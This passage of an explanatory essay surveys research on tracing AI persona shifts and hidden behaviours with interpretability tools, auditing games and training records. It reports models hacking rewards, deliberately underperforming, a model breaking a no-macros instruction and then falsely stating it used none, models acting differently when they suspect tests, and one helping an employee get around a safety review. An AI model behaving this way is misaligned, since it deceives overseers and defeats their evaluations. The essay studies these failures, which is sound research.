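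Another forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, offers three more possible explanations. Identical copies might confuse their identities, but that can't explain a monologue by a single instance. A model short of memory might fall back on spiritual language because it needs less context, but this is unlikely in conversations of only 30 turns, which fill a small part of what Claude can read at once. Finally, the unanswerable question of its own consciousness might push the model towards a philosophy that dissolves the question. If so, the mysticism should fade when the copies never mention consciousness, which researchers could test by steering the opening messages to another subject.

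### What made one habit easier to trace

OpenAI's investigators could search for the word "goblin". Counting its uses showed that it was concentrated in one personality, which pointed to a particular reward, and they could compare attempts with and without the word. Spiritual talk has no such marker, because "consciousness" and "eternal" are ordinary words in a philosophical conversation. Anthropic also found the behaviour across several Claude models and in more than one setting, so there was no single product feature to suspect.

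Anthropic could still attempt a similar audit. It could use a judge model to sort training answers to the same prompt by how spiritual they are, then check whether any reward gives higher scores to the more spiritual ones. It could also search its fine-tuning data for earlier conversations between Claude models, in case the same kind of recycling had strengthened the habit. If the audit found nothing, the next possible cause to examine would be the pre-training text, which is much harder to test.

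A decline is easier to interpret when the cause is known. When mentions of goblins became rarer after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, the company knew what it had changed and could predict that GPT-5.5 might still have the habit. Spiritual talk declined over several Claude releases that differed in many ways. Anthropic doesn't know the cause, so it has no comparable way to predict which setting might bring it back.

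## Why the causes are hard to find: the cases compared

OpenAI traced GPT-5's goblins to a particular reward, but no company has traced a hostile or mystical persona in its chatbot to an equally specific part of its training. The table compares what researchers and developers know about each case's trigger, training cause and internal mechanism.

| Case | Trigger known? | Training cause known? | Mechanism known? | Fix tried | Fix tested outside the original test? |
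|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's Sydney | Partly: long, emotional chats | No | No | Limits on turns | No published test |
| Grok's MechaHitler | Mostly: stray instructions | No | No | Deleting the instructions | Only on replayed threads; the name later returned through web search |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes: a model update | Probably: a reward based on user ratings | No | Restoring the earlier model | No published test |
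| GPT-4o's delusional and mystical chats | Partly: long histories and users' own claims | No | No | Newer models | Yes: large but uneven gains |
| Drift in three open models | Mostly: emotional and philosophical messages | No | Partly: the Assistant Axis | Activation capping | In a few replayed conversations |
| Models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice | Partly: prompts that resemble the training data | Yes | Partly: persona features | Good data, inoculation prompting | Yes: cues brought misbehaviour back |
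| Anthropic's reward-hacking model | Partly: tasks with tools | Yes: rewarded cheating | No | Safety training on chats, inoculation prompting | Yes: safety training left much of it in agentic tasks |
| GPT-5's goblins | Partly: the Nerdy prompt | Mostly: a reward for playfulness | No | Removing the reward, filtering data | No published results |
| Claude's spiritual talk | Partly: open-ended conversations | No | No | None announced | No fix to test; the habit faded later in monologues than in dialogues |

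The training cause is clearest where researchers chose the bad data, or where OpenAI could search its records for the word "goblin". Researchers partly understand the mechanism, but only in models they were already studying. OpenAI found persona features in versions of GPT-4o that it had fine-tuned to misbehave, but its accounts of real users' delusional conversations with GPT-4o don't include this kind of analysis.

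### Features an SAE can miss

Most of the persona features found so far come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the explained variance is 0.7. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether high explained variance means that an SAE has found the right directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE all scored about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%.

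The SAEs mostly found the most frequent directions. If real models resemble this test, an SAE could miss a character that a model rarely plays. But one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models' activations while holding part of each SAE at or near random values. These did about as well as ordinary SAEs at producing features that a language model could label (0.87 against 0.90), picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted changes to a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs often get similar label scores on trained models and on untrained models with random weights.

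A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the feature. OpenAI had better evidence for its toxic persona feature, because changing the feature changed how often the model misbehaved. But if a partly random SAE can edit answers about as well as an ordinary one, a direction can steer a model without being one of the basic units the model computes with.

Labels can also be ambiguous. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) had Claude label features in Llama 3.1 8B. Claude labeled one as detecting step-by-step instructions, especially violent ones disguised as a villain's monologue. One researcher might classify it as an instruction feature and another as a villain feature. Vetter and colleagues used such labels to help choose about 30 candidate features per model. Most of the strongly changed features they examined had no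 obvious link to misalignment. They warn that the selection is subjective and may overlook features whose labels don't sound harmful.

Model diffing with the original model's features can miss new features that fine-tuning creates. Suppose the dictionary of original features contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and fine-tuning adds activity along (0, 0, 1). The new activity has a projection of 0 onto both known directions, so neither feature changes. A larger reconstruction error would suggest that a feature was missing but wouldn't identify it. Vetter and colleagues suggest using crosscoders to look for new features.

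A rise in a feature is also not always a sign of harmful training. Arditi and Chen picked ten features in Llama that seemed relevant to misalignment. Training on bad medical advice raised these features more than training on good data did, but the good data also raised them, which surprised the researchers.

### Steering, removal and random controls

Steering a normal model with a villain feature shows only that the feature can produce villainous answers. Even that evidence would be weak if any large change to the activations made a model misbehave.

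Adding random features tests whether any strong push would cause misalignment. In three of Vetter and colleagues' models, the selected features produced average misalignment rates of 2.2–4.6% at their best settings, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same list of strongly changed features. A strong push alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which depends on the feature the researchers add.

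Arditi and Chen set their ten features to zero in one layer of each misaligned model. Misalignment fell substantially and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained, so the features contributed to the behaviour but did not fully explain it.

Removal tests can also mislead. If either of two features is enough to produce a malicious answer, removing one may change nothing, even though it was contributing before. Removing a direction that many computations share can stop the behaviour by disrupting something else. Nadaf partly checked for this in his experiment on harmful advice by removing a random subspace for comparison. Even a successful removal doesn't explain why the feature became active.

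### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. The test included jailbreaks absent from the training examples.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

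Partly because of these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. The team still found SAEs useful for exploring data. For instance, SAEs had revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods were about as good at finding such problems.

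Neel Nanda (2025) reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had found SAEs good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The persona research fits this distinction fairly well. OpenAI used an SAE to find features for sarcasm and satire without having to name them in advance, whereas a direction found by subtraction was enough to track and limit drift from the Assistant.

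### Activations described in plain language

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to do this. One model turns an activation into a short description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the reward, so the description has to preserve much of the information. These natural language autoencoders (NLAs) reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

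Their most useful result came from studying why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA had described the user as a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

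The descriptions also contain false statements. An NLA may correctly identify the subject as Korean history but name a book the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. However, they could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model "believes". The model writing the description could have inferred those on its own.

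One experiment tested whether an NLA's description captured something that affected the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always chose an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model at one token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

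In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether an NLA can reveal why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had influenced the answer.

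The judge's results stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. On two other tests, in which the NLA had to reveal mathematical reasoning or the period of a book, performance fell with further training even though reconstruction kept improving. So a description that is better for reconstructing an activation can be less useful to an investigator.

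Activation oracles, a related tool that answers questions about activations, can also develop blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes training an oracle on activations from models that hide a secret word. This training could make the oracle unable to detect the concept it was supposed to reveal.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers test such tools in auditing games, where one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier games with human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. In the other, the models' answers alone weren't enough to identify which models deliberately underperformed on tests.

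Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours that it would rarely admit to. Some of these behaviours resembled the persona shifts seen in products, including constant flattery, attempts to make users emotionally attached, and a tone that became much peppier as the conversation went on. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

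| Tools available to the agent | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and a helper model that gets the target to write user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examined or changed activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools overall. With SAEs, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using the prompting tool that wrote the start of replies. Steering towards honesty led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

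The training method mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were trained less thoroughly against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and were trained more strongly against confessing. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

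Good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. The agent read summaries that described the peppy model's rising enthusiasm and still mistook it for flattery. A more capable agent might do better. But even a perfect score would show only that the agent had identified the behaviour, because finding the training data that caused it or the computation that produced it wasn't part of the game.

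Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder task. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about flaws in reward models from invented documents about a fictional research paper, and had then learned to exploit those flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited such flaws. Agents with an NLA could do this without searching the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help.

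However, agents that could search only the pre-training text did well without the NLA, because a search for "reward model" quickly led them to the invented documents. Agents did worse when they could also search the later training data, because they tended to assume the fault came from post-training and searched there first.

### Behaviours nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for these tools to detect. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a concept active in contexts where it doesn't belong, so an investigator can look for anything that seems out of place. This matters because most of the evidence about malicious personas comes from narrowly fine-tuned models.

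In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that had arisen without such training. Their system finds a surprising answer to a prompt, edits the prompt in several ways, and samples 30 answers to each version. For example, the names of a short program's inputs led Gemma 3 27B to misread how the program picked a random number. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b".

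The researchers then asked other models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use SAEs, activation oracles or NLAs. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models tested, and this held for predictors from three companies. The tools changed some predictions, but the misleading changes offset the helpful ones. The NLA outputs often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

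In this comparison, the predictors could read the model's activations but couldn't steer it, because steering would come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find causes, but not against removal tests.

Editing prompts also costs only about $1–2 per investigation. One investigation traced a model's helping an employee get around a safety review to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". The instructions xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour were similarly general. This method finds triggers, but it doesn't explain why training made a model respond to a trigger that way, or what happens inside the model when it does.

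### What Anthropic found in its own models

A company can use these tools on models that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's audits are among the most detailed public examples, but none of the audits described here explains a change of character.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and a separate analysis tracing the influence of SAE features supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model wrote the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

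In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model broke an instruction not to use macros, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output didn't mention. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers similarly used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

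These findings suggest what was active inside the model at the time, but they don't show which training examples or rewards had made graders so prominent. Karvonen and colleagues note that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use internal tools on questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model suspects a test without saying so. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

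### Long chats, rare failures and suspected tests

The input to a model in a product includes system prompts, search results and sometimes memories of earlier chats. To explain a shift, the company has to recover all of that text and the version of the model that was running. Grok's stray instructions, for example, were missing from the prompt that xAI tested before release.

Long conversations also take a lot of computation to examine. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The conversations in which people developed delusions could run to hundreds of messages. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging activations over several tokens before describing them. This helped when the evidence was spread throughout a passage, as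 with invented facts, but hurt when it was concentrated at one point, as with a secret word. Averaging may work for persona drift, since Lu and colleagues measured it from averages over whole answers.

Some failures are too rare for ordinary tests. If a behaviour appears in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, about 50,000 of them would see it every week. Researchers can find more harmful behaviour by repeating each question. In all the fine-tuned models that Weckauff and colleagues tested, more questions produced a harmful answer when asked ten times than when asked once.

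Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. According to Nanda, Anthropic's tests initially found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model was unusually good at recognising tests. Anthropic measured how the model's activations differed between prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations. This seemed to make the model treat the tests as real, so the researchers could use them again.

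Claude Opus 4.6 often showed signs of suspecting a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcripts in which at least one natural language autoencoder (NLA) description referred to a test. The share exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports a share below 1% for real Claude.ai conversations whose users had allowed training on their data. The measure can also miss suspicion, and on a test involving blackmail it detected less than the model openly wrote. If conversations with simulated users look artificial, a chatbot could also suspect tests of persona drift and seem more stable in them than it is with real people.

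### What internal tools are good for

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that tools which describe activations will become a main way to study models. Future versions might identify which earlier words shaped an activation, or predict the effect of changing it. That would bring researchers much closer to finding root causes. For now, an NLA can't show which part of an activation led to its description, and current tools did not improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments.

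Monitoring is a more modest goal than finding the cause, because a monitor can rely on a warning sign without explaining it, as long as the sign is reliable. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be able to watch for unsafe behaviour with little compute. A company could also use the Assistant Axis to flag a conversation for review without knowing why the model had drifted, although this would also flag harmless stories.

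Nanda thinks interpretability has uses beyond monitoring. His example is a model that puts a serious security flaw into code for monitoring AI systems. Developers would need to know whether the model was confused or acting deliberately, and he thinks interpretability researchers could help find out, with or without looking at activations. However, he has largely given up on fully reverse-engineering models, and he describes the field as "not a silver bullet".

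The goblin audit supports putting more effort into training records. OpenAI found the responsible reward by comparing scores, and so knew what to change. It reported no analysis of activations. The agents that searched the pre-training text in Anthropic's auditing game also did well without internal tools. Researchers have so far learned more about the training causes in the table from records and controlled training experiments than from activations. That may partly reflect what companies choose to publish.

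But investigators need to know what to search for, and that is hard to work out for spiritual talk or for a Hitler persona learned from harmless facts. Internal tools might help. In the case of Claude's Russian replies, the NLA's descriptions gave investigators an idea of what kind of faulty example to look for in the data. The tool may not have been essential even there, because Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the NLA study, found that Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone.
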